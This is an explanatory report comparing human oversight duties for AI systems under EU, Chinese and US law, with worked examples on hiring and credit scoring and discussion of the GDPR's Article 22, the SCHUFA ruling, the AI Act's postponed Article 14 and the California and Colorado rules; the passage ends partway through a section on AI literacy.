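# Human oversight requirements in Chinese, EU and US AI rules

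## What a human oversight clause is and which rules contain one

A human oversight clause is a provision in a law, regulation or guideline that requires a person to monitor an artificial intelligence (AI) system, be able to change or stop what it does, or review its decisions. The European Union, China and the United States all have such clauses, for systems as different as credit scoring and companion chatbots. Similar wording can refer to different duties. Lawyers use the term "human oversight" both for a clause that requires a software maker to build in a stop control and for one that gives a rejected loan applicant the right to have a person review the decision.

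Take an employer that receives 400 applications for one post. Software scores every application and presents a ranked list to a recruiter, who interviews the top ten. A lawmaker who is uneasy about this arrangement could demand any of five things from the people around the software:

1. A person must be involved in the decision. The recruiter has to weigh the applications herself and may not simply pass the list along.
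2. Someone must equip her to oversee the tool before it goes into use, with training, and with output that she can interpret.
3. She must be able to override the ranking, for instance by inviting the candidate in 140th place, or to stop the tool altogether.
4. Only a person may take certain decisions. The software may advise on a rejection, but the rejection itself must come from the recruiter.
5. A person must review complaints, so that an applicant who has lost out can ask for a fresh look at the case.

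An employer can meet one of these demands and fail the rest. A recruiter may have full authority to reorder the list but, with no training and ninety seconds per applicant, little chance of using it well. A right to review helps only the applicants who know they can complain. The three jurisdictions therefore have to be compared duty by duty, rather than by whether their laws require human oversight.

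Colorado's attorney general published draft rules in August 2026 on automated decisions, including hiring. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the draft addresses what an employer must tell a rejected applicant, who is qualified to conduct human review and which records the employer must keep. It also offers two alternative tests for whether the law covers a tool, and the choice between them will determine whether some of the most common recruiting tools are covered.

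A "human in the loop" must act on the system's output before it has any effect, as when the recruiter must approve each invitation. A "human on the loop" watches the system act by itself and can step in, as when the software sends the invitations and the recruiter can cancel them. These common terms describe the person's place in the workflow, but not whether the person has the time, information or authority to disagree with the system's output.

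### Who carries the duties

The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. In the hiring case, these are the software company and the employer. US state laws use "developer" instead of "provider". Under Colorado's new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, a developer is also anyone doing business in the state who sells or licenses a covered tool, makes a component for one, or deliberately modifies a technology so that it becomes one. An employer that rebuilds a general product to screen applicants could therefore be both developer and deployer. EU data-protection law uses the term "controller" and China's uses "personal information handler", which in the hiring case would usually mean the employer.

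The overseer is the person whom an organisation assigns to monitor a system or review its outputs, here the recruiter. The EU and state rules put the legal duty on the organisation, not on her, but she has to make oversight work. An overseer's typical weakness is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine missed. If the software misreads a strong application and ranks it 140th, the recruiter may never open it. In EU law, the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* names automation bias and describes it as automatic reliance or over-reliance on a system's output, particularly when the system supplies recommendations for people to decide on.

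### The main instruments

A binding rule is one that a court or regulator can enforce against the people or organisations it addresses. Soft law means guidelines, frameworks, policy opinions and voluntary standards that carry no direct legal penalty. Some documents have features of both. China's recommended national standards are not enforceable, but regulators widely refer to them when assessing whether a company has complied with the law, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. In the United States, memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how federal agencies operate, bind those agencies, but a new administration can replace them without asking Congress. The current memorandum, M-25-21, replaced one that was about a year old.

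| Instrument | Issuer | Legal force | Whom it addresses | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | European Parliament and Council | Binding | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | High-risk duties: 2 December 2027 (listed uses), 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | European Parliament and Council | Binding | Organisations that control the processing of personal data | 25 May 2018 |
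| Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) | Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress | Binding | Organisations and individuals that handle personal information | 1 November 2021 |
| AI ethics review measures (trial) | China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, with other bodies | Binding | Organisations whose AI activities need ethics review | March 2026 |
| Measures on human-like AI interaction services | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other bodies | Binding | Providers of companion and similar services | 15 July 2026 |
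| Opinions on AI agents | Chinese central government bodies | Soft law | Regulators and industry, without direct penalties | Issued May 2026 |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee | Soft law | Industry and standards bodies, without direct penalties | Issued September 2025 |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | US Office of Management and Budget | Binding within the executive branch | Federal agencies | Issued 3 April 2025; safeguards for high-impact AI due by 3 April 2026 |
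| California rules on automated decisions | California Privacy Protection Agency | Binding | Businesses above the thresholds of the state's privacy act | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Colorado General Assembly | Binding | Developers and deployers doing business in the state | 1 January 2027, with enforcement subject to a court order |

In this table, a "high-risk" AI system falls in a category that the EU AI Act subjects to its strictest product requirements. "High-impact" is the US federal government's term for agency uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety and therefore need minimum safeguards.

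The same hiring tool would be subject to very different rules depending on who uses it and where. M-25-21 applies only to federal agencies, so it does not cover a private employer in Texas. A small employer in California may also be exempt, because the state's rules cover only businesses that meet at least one of three thresholds. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists these as roughly $28 million in annual gross revenue, the personal information of 100,000 or more consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's law has no such size exemption and also covers nonprofits.

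### The EU postponement

As of December 2026, the EU's human oversight requirements for high-risk systems are law but do not yet apply. Most were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which lawyers call the AI Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates. Stand-alone systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, have until 2 December 2027 to comply. AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices and toys, has until 2 August 2028.

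The amendment delays all of Article 14, which covers human oversight, because the article is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. The provisions on general-purpose models kept their timetable, as did most of the transparency duties, such as telling users that they are dealing with an AI system. National Law Review's warning to companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause is therefore fair for the Act as a whole.

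The reasons for the extension were partly technical. Companies that follow harmonised standards (European technical standards) are presumed to comply with the Act once the Official Journal cites those standards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the standards as a major implementation challenge that contributed to the extension. The amendment also requires the Commission to ask the European standards bodies for unified standards, so that a manufacturer can follow one set for both the AI Act and the older product laws.

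A listed system that reaches the EU market before 2 December 2027 falls under the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. A ranking tool on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 until it is substantially modified, which gives makers some reason to sell early and change little. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if no one substantially modifies them.

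Besides changing the date for regulated products, the amendment moved machinery to a part of the Act where fewer of its obligations apply. It also lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where a sector's law contains equivalent ones for AI. Manufacturers of machines and devices may therefore have some oversight duties under product legislation instead of Article 14.

Until the new dates arrive, the GDPR is the main protection for European job applicants. It has applied since 2018 and restricts certain fully automated decisions, but it is a data-protection law and was not written as a set of design requirements for AI.

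### China's layers

China has no single AI statute either. Legal 500 describes a "small-incision" approach, in which authorities write a targeted rule for each technology or risk as it emerges, based on existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. A dedicated AI law appears in the National People's Congress's work plans for 2025 and 2026, but the legislature has published no official draft. Two groups of scholars have written their own drafts, which have no legal effect. One includes a dedicated regulator and licences for high-risk activities.

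China's position on human oversight is spread across several texts. The PIPL governs automated decisions that use personal information, which would include ranking job applicants. The ethics review measures apply at an earlier stage, when an internal committee examines most AI activities within their scope. Outside experts may have to examine the riskiest, such as highly autonomous systems in safety-critical settings. The measures on human-like interaction services cover AI companions and would not apply to a hiring tool.

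Regulators have most recently turned to AI agents, which are systems that plan tasks and carry them out with limited human intervention. Zhao observes in *China's new AI rules* that open-source agent technology has spread rapidly since late 2025, and that earlier Chinese regulations gave little guidance on it. The government has so far responded with an opinion, which sets direction but creates no penalties. Zhao dates the developments on ethics, agents and human-like AI to July 2026, whereas Legal 500 has the ethics review measures in effect from March. The March date is more specific because it refers to those measures by name.

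### State rules without a federal statute

The US Congress has not enacted general duties on AI, and has spent much of its effort on AI arguing over whether to stop the states from legislating. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes the first attempt, in 2025, when House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to the budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it after members of both parties and Republican governors objected on grounds of child safety and states' rights. In June 2026, a bipartisan House proposal sought to pre-empt state AI laws (displace them by federal law) for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Lawmakers disagree about how much state law to displace, and have also struggled to agree on a national standard to replace it. The president can instruct federal agencies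 without Congress, which is why the main federal oversight clause applies only to the government's own use of AI.

The White House has tried to restrain the states by other means, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. A legislative framework followed in March 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, sought comment on a proposed statement that a federal regulatory scheme overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

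None of these is a statute. Under the US Constitution, acts of Congress, treaties and properly authorised agency regulations override conflicting state law, but an executive order cannot by itself void a state statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the Federal Trade Commission also lacks this power.

The leading bill in Congress would probably preserve the oversight duties. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar new state obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It expressly preserves state rules for deployers, and Colorado's human review duty falls on deployers. The bill's effect would still depend heavily on how broadly courts read "developer". In November Trahan went further and called for a federal floor, which would let states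 keep more protective laws. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Obernolte and Trahan are rewriting the bill to move it closer to a federal floor.

In Colorado, the conflict has reached a court. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the state's 2024 AI Act. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI claimed, among other things, that the Act burdened interstate commerce, was unconstitutionally vague and violated the Equal Protection Clause. The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, arguing that the Act "compels discrimination". On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the 2024 Act and dropped its duties to assess and manage risk. The department's argument targeted the old law's provisions against algorithmic discrimination, and it seems less likely to defeat a right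 to have a person reconsider a decision.

That right may not be enforceable in January. On 27 April, at the request of both sides, the court barred the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 Act or any replacement passed in the same session. The order covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the law while the case runs. The statute can therefore take effect on 1 January 2027 while the attorney general, its only enforcer, is still barred from enforcing it. As the order is worded, the attorney general could not act against an employer for ignoring a request for human review during that period, even after the period ended.

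Lawyers disagree about when the motion is due. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that xAI had 28 days from either the final state regulations or the passage of a replacement law. Davis Wright Tremaine counted from the new law, which gave a deadline of 11 June. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) counts from the end of the attorney general's rulemaking, which would allow a motion as late as January 2027. The suit was still pending as of late October.

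The attorney general's office has continued work on the rules, which the law requires it to adopt before 1 January. It issued an interim draft on 6 October, held a hearing on 26 October and kept the start date. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for a grace period of at least twelve months after the final rules are published. The office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw objects that such a promise does not bind it later.

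California's rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. xAI's separate suit there concerns a different law, on the disclosure of training data.

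## When a person's involvement takes a decision outside the rules

Some of these laws require human involvement, while in others it determines whether certain rules apply. If an employer's software rejects an applicant by itself, data-protection law in the EU, China and California requires extra safeguards. If a recruiter makes the same decision with the software's help, some or all of those safeguards may not apply. Employers therefore have a reason to involve a person, and to spend as little on that involvement as the law allows. The minimum involvement depends on the wording of each law.

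### The GDPR's "based solely"

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and e-recruiting without any human intervention. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, safeguards apply, including a right to human intervention.

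Read literally, "solely" would let a company avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), which lawyers call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the lending decisions.

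The Court did not accept that last point, which would have made the score only preparation and meant that only the bank's later act could count as a decision. It set out three conditions for Article 22(1): there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a credit score. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated profiling. On effects, the German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court concluded that producing the score is itself the decision where the score plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit.

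The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If SCHUFA were treated as having made no decision, OQ could not have demanded that SCHUFA explain the automated logic, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated. The Court also described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which a company can infringe even if the person affected never invokes it.

The judgment's reach is less clear. The Court took "almost all cases" from the German court's findings and set no percentage. As Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, it was doubtful whether a score counts as a decision at all, and the Court relied on the German court's description to settle this. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the case to mean that staff involvement did not help the banks, because their staff followed the scores almost every time. That is a fair account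 of the result, although the Court did not examine what any bank employee did.

The circumvention argument also depended on there being three parties: the agency, the bank and the applicant. It applies less clearly to a lender that calculates its own scores and has its own clerk approve them, because the process is not split between companies. But it would be odd if a bank could avoid Article 22 by calculating a score itself when the same score from an outside agency would count as a prohibited decision.

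### Symbolic involvement at Uber and Ola

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with the single-company situation on 4 April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, when it ruled on drivers' claims against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. It argued that employees on a specialised risk team had reviewed the cases. The district court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that the employees' part was much more than symbolic. Nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts, and Uber had given little information about the reviewers' qualifications.

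In the Ola case, the district court treated automatic deductions from drivers' earnings as solely automated decisions. The appeal court also applied Article 22 to the profiles and fraud scores that Ola's software assigned to drivers.

These rulings do not bind courts in other member states, but they match guidance that the European data-protection authorities endorsed in 2018. Under that guidance, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam court added that a company that relies on its reviewers has to show what they did.

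The drivers needed information about systems they could not see. Turki (2026) notes in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that Uber drivers have used GDPR access requests to defend their rights as workers. Without such requests, a driver will rarely know whether a person read the file.

### The pending reform of Article 22

The postponement of the AI Act was half of a package. The other half, the Digital Omnibus on data, would amend the GDPR and is still under negotiation. The Commission proposed changing Article 22 from a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions into a list of conditions under which they are allowed. Member states resisted. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, the first compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to the article's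 "architecture".

A narrower change was still under discussion in May. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised compromise text, has a recital (an explanatory passage in the preamble) on the exception for contracts. At present, a rejected borrower can argue that an automated refusal was not "necessary" for a contract, since an employee could have made the decision. Under the recital, a company would not be barred from automating a decision just because a person could also have made it. The recital also restates the individual's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions.

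If that wording survives, the meaning of "solely" will not change, but it will matter less. A lender that could rely on the contract exception would have less need to argue that its clerk was really involved, although it would still owe the applicant the exception's safeguards.

The May text would also let companies treat an access request as excessive if they can show that the requester's intention is abusive, for example to adversely affect a judicial procedure. A company in litigation with its drivers might try to apply this to their requests. Turki describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded that the Commission's proposal weakens the data-protection rights of all workers in the EU.

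None of this is law, and any of it can change until the Council and Parliament agree on a text. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects Parliament to settle its own in February 2027.

### China's right to refuse

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law has a similar trigger but different consequences. When an organisation uses automated decision-making to reach a decision that has a major impact on a person's rights and interests, the person may demand an explanation and may refuse to accept a decision made only by automated means.

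The word "only" appears in the right to refuse but not in the right to an explanation. On the plain wording, a bank that involves a clerk in a decision may remove the customer's right to refuse it, but must still explain how the automated part worked. The article's general duties also don't depend on the word "only". They require automated decisions to be transparent and their results fair, and prohibit unreasonably different prices for different people.

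China appears to have no judgment or regulatory interpretation that, like SCHUFA, authoritatively settles how much human involvement means a decision is no longer made "only" by automated means. A court could read the word literally, so that any employee's approval would be enough, or it could require the employee to have exercised some judgment. The article's purpose favours the second reading, because under the first a company could defeat the right by having an employee click to approve each decision. Companies planning their compliance cannot be sure which reading a court would adopt.

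The two laws also differ in who has to act. In the EU, the lender breaks the law by making a prohibited decision, whether or not the borrower objects. In China, the borrower has to refuse the decision, which she can do only if she knows that software made it.

### How California narrowed its definition

The California Privacy Protection Agency first proposed a much wider test. Its *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) covered technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it. A tool substantially facilitated a decision if a person used its output as a key factor. The draft's example was a score that a human reviewer uses as a primary factor in a significant decision about a consumer. That text would have covered the recruiter with her ranked list even if she thought hard about every name on it.

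The draft treated ordinary office software the same way. An employer that used a spreadsheet to find the shared traits of its best managers, and then promoted junior staff who had those traits, would have been using automated decision-making technology. A manager who used a spreadsheet to combine colleagues' evaluation scores would not have been, because the spreadsheet only organised human judgments.

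In 2025 the agency replaced "substantially facilitate" with "substantially replace", which it defined as using a tool's output to make a decision without human involvement. Its replies to public comments, in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, show what counts as involvement. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
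- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If any of these is missing, the law treats the decision as made by the tool. The business must then carry out a risk assessment, notify people before using the tool, and let them opt out and find out how it was used.

Companies still found the test too demanding. Some wanted "relevant" information changed to "necessary" information, and argued that a reviewer should only need to be equipped to analyse outputs "when appropriate", not have to review each result. The agency refused, though it accepted that the reviewer does not have to examine all information. Another commenter said the rules should cover only fully automated systems. The agency replied that the statute is not limited to "solely" automated decisions.

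The refusal to accept occasional review matters for the ranked list, because the recruiter who interviews the top ten of 400 applicants has reviewed only those ten. If she never opens the other 390 files, she has probably not analysed the output and other relevant information about those applicants. Commenters also asked the agency to exempt software that recruiters use to narrow a pool by search terms. The agency declined and said the rules would apply if a business used such software to make a significant decision without human involvement.

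Other critics argued that the narrower definition was too lenient because it treats any process with a bare minimum of human involvement as free from risk. They said a reviewer should have sufficient time and resources as well as authority. The agency answered that the duty to analyse the output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it. This makes the rule stricter than it looks, but the words "time" and "resources" appear in the agency's explanation and not in the test itself, so a business that reads only the regulation could miss the requirement.

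### Tests that a signature does not switch off

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* instead applies its duties when a tool's output "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one on a loan, a job or a home. The output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. The definition does not depend on whether a person made the final decision. The employer is still covered when the recruiter approves a ranked list, because the ranking shaped her choice.

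An employer might object that the ranking did not "affect the outcome" for an applicant whom the recruiter would have rejected anyway. The statute gives some support to a broader reading, because its examples end with "otherwise meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made", which describes the process rather than one applicant's result. The attorney general may clarify the term by rule, including with presumptions and "objective indicators". For example, a presumption that an output has no material influence when a trained employee reviews the file independently would reintroduce a threshold based on human involvement, which the statute left out.

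Human involvement plays a part in one of the act's exclusions, which covers a tool that someone uses solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. A program that condenses each application to half a page, without a score or recommendation, may therefore fall outside the act. But the exclusion depends on what the software produces, so an employer cannot make a scoring tool qualify by adding a reviewer.

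Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act is closer to Colorado's approach than to the GDPR's. A system on the Act's high-risk list is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision-making. The system must meet one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task; it improves the result of a completed human activity; it detects departures from earlier decision patterns and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review; or it does preparatory work for an assessment. Software that sorts incoming applications by document type would plausibly count as performing a narrow procedural task.

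The exemption never covers a listed system that profiles people, which is always high-risk. The provider must also make and document the assessment before the system goes on the market. Nobody knows then how attentive a particular customer's staff will be, so the exemption depends on what the system is for. A deployer therefore cannot make a high-risk scoring tool exempt by assigning a diligent employee to it.

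### A clerk who confirms 98% of scores

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications. Its own software scores each one, passing 900 and failing 100. A clerk confirms the result in 980 cases and changes it in 20. The table compares two versions of her job. In one, she sees the score and a button. In the other, she reads the whole file, understands the score and can change the result.

| Test | Clerk sees only the score | Clerk reads the file and can change the result |
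|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(1) | Very likely covered | Probably not covered, unless the score still plays the determining role |
| China's PIPL, Article 24 | Right to an explanation; right to refuse depends on the meaning of "only" | Right to an explanation; probably no right to refuse |
| California | Covered | Not covered |
| Colorado | Covered | Covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | High-risk | High-risk |

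The clerk's 98% confirmation rate does not decide any row by itself. Under the GDPR, the outcome after SCHUFA depends on how often a low score leads to a refusal, which can vary even when the confirmation rate stays at 98%. If all 20 of the clerk's changes approved applicants whom the software had failed, then a fifth of the low scorers got their loans, and a court could hardly find that a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases. If all 20 changes refused applicants whom the software had passed, then every low scorer was refused.

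In California, how often a clerk overturns the model's results is at most a clue to whether the clerk's involvement meets the test. A clerk who analyses every file meets it even if they agree with a good model 98% of the time, but overturning one result in five at random would not be enough. The state's privacy act also exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes much of what a consumer lender holds, so in this example the test applies only to the lender's remaining data.

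The Colorado row is the simplest because a credit score that decides most cases is far more than a minimal factor. A lender can use the adverse-action notice it already sends under federal credit law, as long as the notice also contains what the state requires. Rejected applicants can then ask for a human review, even though a human already approved the rejection.

The clerk's involvement does not affect whether the AI Act classifies a system as high-risk. Systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals are on the high-risk list, except those used to detect fraud. The Article 6(3) exemption does not cover systems that profile people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, and the CJEU treated SCHUFA's scoring as meeting it, so the exemption is unavailable here. The clerk's role matters later, when the lender has to show that someone competent oversees the system.

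### The nominal reviewer

The clerk in the example would need a little over eight hours to get through 1,000 applications at thirty seconds each, compared with 250 hours at fifteen minutes each. If thirty seconds were enough to escape the rules, a lender could skip the notices, opt-outs and risk assessment for about one day's wages. Critics of California's definition told the agency that businesses had already used minimal human involvement to avoid New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates automated hiring tools.

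Courts and regulators are usually said to look at the substance of a person's involvement. The Amsterdam ruling supports this, and the California Privacy Protection Agency insists that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage". But the company holds the evidence of what that person did. The Uber drivers lost on the question of human involvement in 2021 and won only on appeal, two years later. A rejected borrower with a few hundred dollars at stake is unlikely to pursue a case through an appeal, and she may not suspect that the person who signed her letter never read her file.

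Another argument for a threshold like California's is that it gives businesses an incentive to do oversight properly. A business that wants to avoid the rules has to pay for a reviewer who understands the tool, looks at other evidence and can reject the tool's output, and applicants might benefit more from that review than from another notice. Colorado's law lacks this incentive because its disclosure duties are the same however good the first reviewer was. The argument is reasonable if the regulator checks often enough to make thirty-second reviews a real legal risk. But it also assumes that a reviewer with time and authority will disagree with a wrong score, and experiments on automation bias give some reason to doubt that.

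## What must be in place before use: the system and its overseer

A recruiter who does not know what a score of 62 means has little basis for disagreeing with it, even if she has the time and authority to change the result. Some oversight rules therefore apply before anyone relies on a system. The EU AI Act requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee, and the deployer to find and equip those people. In China, a committee examines an AI project before it starts. US federal agencies follow a White House memorandum that lists minimum practices for high-impact AI.

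### What the provider has to build

Article 14(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use, including through suitable interface tools. A "review" button would not be enough if it opened a screen showing only a name and a rank. But the article does not define "effectively" or specify how many of a system's errors an overseer should catch.

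Article 14(2) comes closest to a test. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Separate articles cover training data and accuracy, so oversight is partly a backstop, and a provider that knows its tool marks down applicants with career breaks cannot simply leave recruiters to correct for it by hand. The aim also extends to reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider that sells its tool as an aid to recruiters must take into account that some busy employers will let it reject applications that no one has read.

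Under Article 14(3), oversight measures must be "commensurate" with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. Software that sends rejection letters automatically needs more oversight than software that suggests an order for interviews. The provider can build measures into the product where technically feasible, such as a screen that shows which parts of an application lowered its score. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a limit on how many files one recruiter handles in a day. Paragraph 3 allows "either one or both", so read alone it would let a provider put every measure in the manual. That would be hard to defend under paragraph 1, which sets a requirement for the system's design.

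Article 14(4) turns to the overseer. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools and methods available.

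The same paragraph covers overriding an output and stopping the system.

The word "enabled" limits the provider's duty. If the software displays a warning that its scores are unreliable for applicants with foreign degrees and the recruiter ignores it, the provider has probably met that duty, because it gave her the means to understand the limitation. The provider's position is much weaker if the warning appears only in a technical annex that recruiters won't open.

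The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" gives the provider more discretion. The provider can argue that a simple tool needs only a short explanation, or that a detailed breakdown of every score would cost too much for the risk involved. The provider makes this judgment first, and for most of the listed uses, including hiring, it also assesses its own compliance before the system goes on sale. A regulator may disagree later, when employers are already using the product.

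The clause on automation bias is unusual for a product rule because it concerns the user's state of mind. A provider can print a warning or show how often the tool has been wrong, but it can't make a recruiter sceptical. The word "remain" suggests that a single line in the manual would not be enough. Whether awareness of the bias changes what people do is a question for experiments.

Much of this information reaches the deployer through the instructions for use, which Article 13 requires. They must describe the system's capabilities and limits, including its accuracy, and the oversight measures, including any technical aids to interpreting the output. Article 26(1) obliges deployers to follow these instructions when using a high-risk system, so if the provider's manual sets a daily limit on files, the employer must respect it.

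An employer may also build its own tool from a general-purpose product, such as a chatbot that it sets up to rank applicants. It then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must meet Article 14 itself, although it may know little about the underlying model. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation that postponed the high-risk duties, specifies the help that the original provider owes such a company, including information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer to explain the model without the original provider's help.

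### What the deployer has to staff

The provider cannot choose who oversees the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

In the hiring case, competence would include the ability to judge an application without the score. Training would cover the particular tool and its known weaknesses. A recruiter has authority if she can depart from the ranking without first persuading her manager. "Support", the vaguest of the four, plausibly includes enough time for each application and someone to ask when a result looks odd, but the article mentions neither.

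Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The Act therefore sets no ratio of overseers to decisions, and one recruiter may oversee several tools. An employer could give each overseer a very large workload. A regulator would then have to show that the overseers lacked the necessary support, unless the employer had exceeded a limit set in the provider's instructions.

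A deployer's other duties depend on the overseer noticing problems. The deployer must monitor the system according to its instructions for use. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Financial institutions satisfy the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law. A bank must still assign a competent person to oversee its credit-scoring system, because this exception does not cover staffing.

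Companies do not always see these duties as theirs. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a practitioner who prepares deployers for the Act says a common reaction to Article 26 is "That is the vendor's job". The article predates the postponement and reflects one adviser's clients, but the mistake is easy to make because a buyer may assume that a compliant product comes with compliant oversight. An employer that gives a well-designed tool to an untrained temporary worker breaches Article 26, and the provider does not. If the worker is well trained but the tool shows her only a rank, the fault lies mainly with the provider, and the employer can do little except buy a different tool.

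The 2026 amendment left the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26 unchanged, but for some products it may separate the design requirements for the system from the duty to provide a trained overseer. The Commission's power to limit duties that a sector's law already covers extends to Article 14 but not to Article 26. For AI in machinery, the Commission must carry over the Act's design requirements into product law by August 2028, but not Article 26. A factory's duty to put a trained overseer beside such a machine will therefore have to come from other law, such as workplace-safety rules.

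Some deployers must also put their plans in writing before first use. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to price life and health insurance or to assess creditworthiness, as a bank does when it scores borrowers. The assessment describes, among other things, the people likely to be affected, the risks to them and how the deployer will carry out human oversight. A private company that ranks applicants for its own vacancies usually does not have to do one, so Article 27 does not require it to record who oversees the tool or how.

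The amendment made the assessment easier to complete. The EU's AI Office must supply a questionnaire, which may be an automated tool. If a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR already meets one of the obligations in Article 27, the deployer can refer to it or copy the relevant parts. However, an assessment that concentrates on personal data may contain little about the overseer, in which case the deployer would have to write that part from scratch.

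### A weaker duty on AI literacy

Article 4, on AI literacy, is the only EU duty discussed here that already applies. It has applied since February 2025 and covers providers and deployers of all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy.

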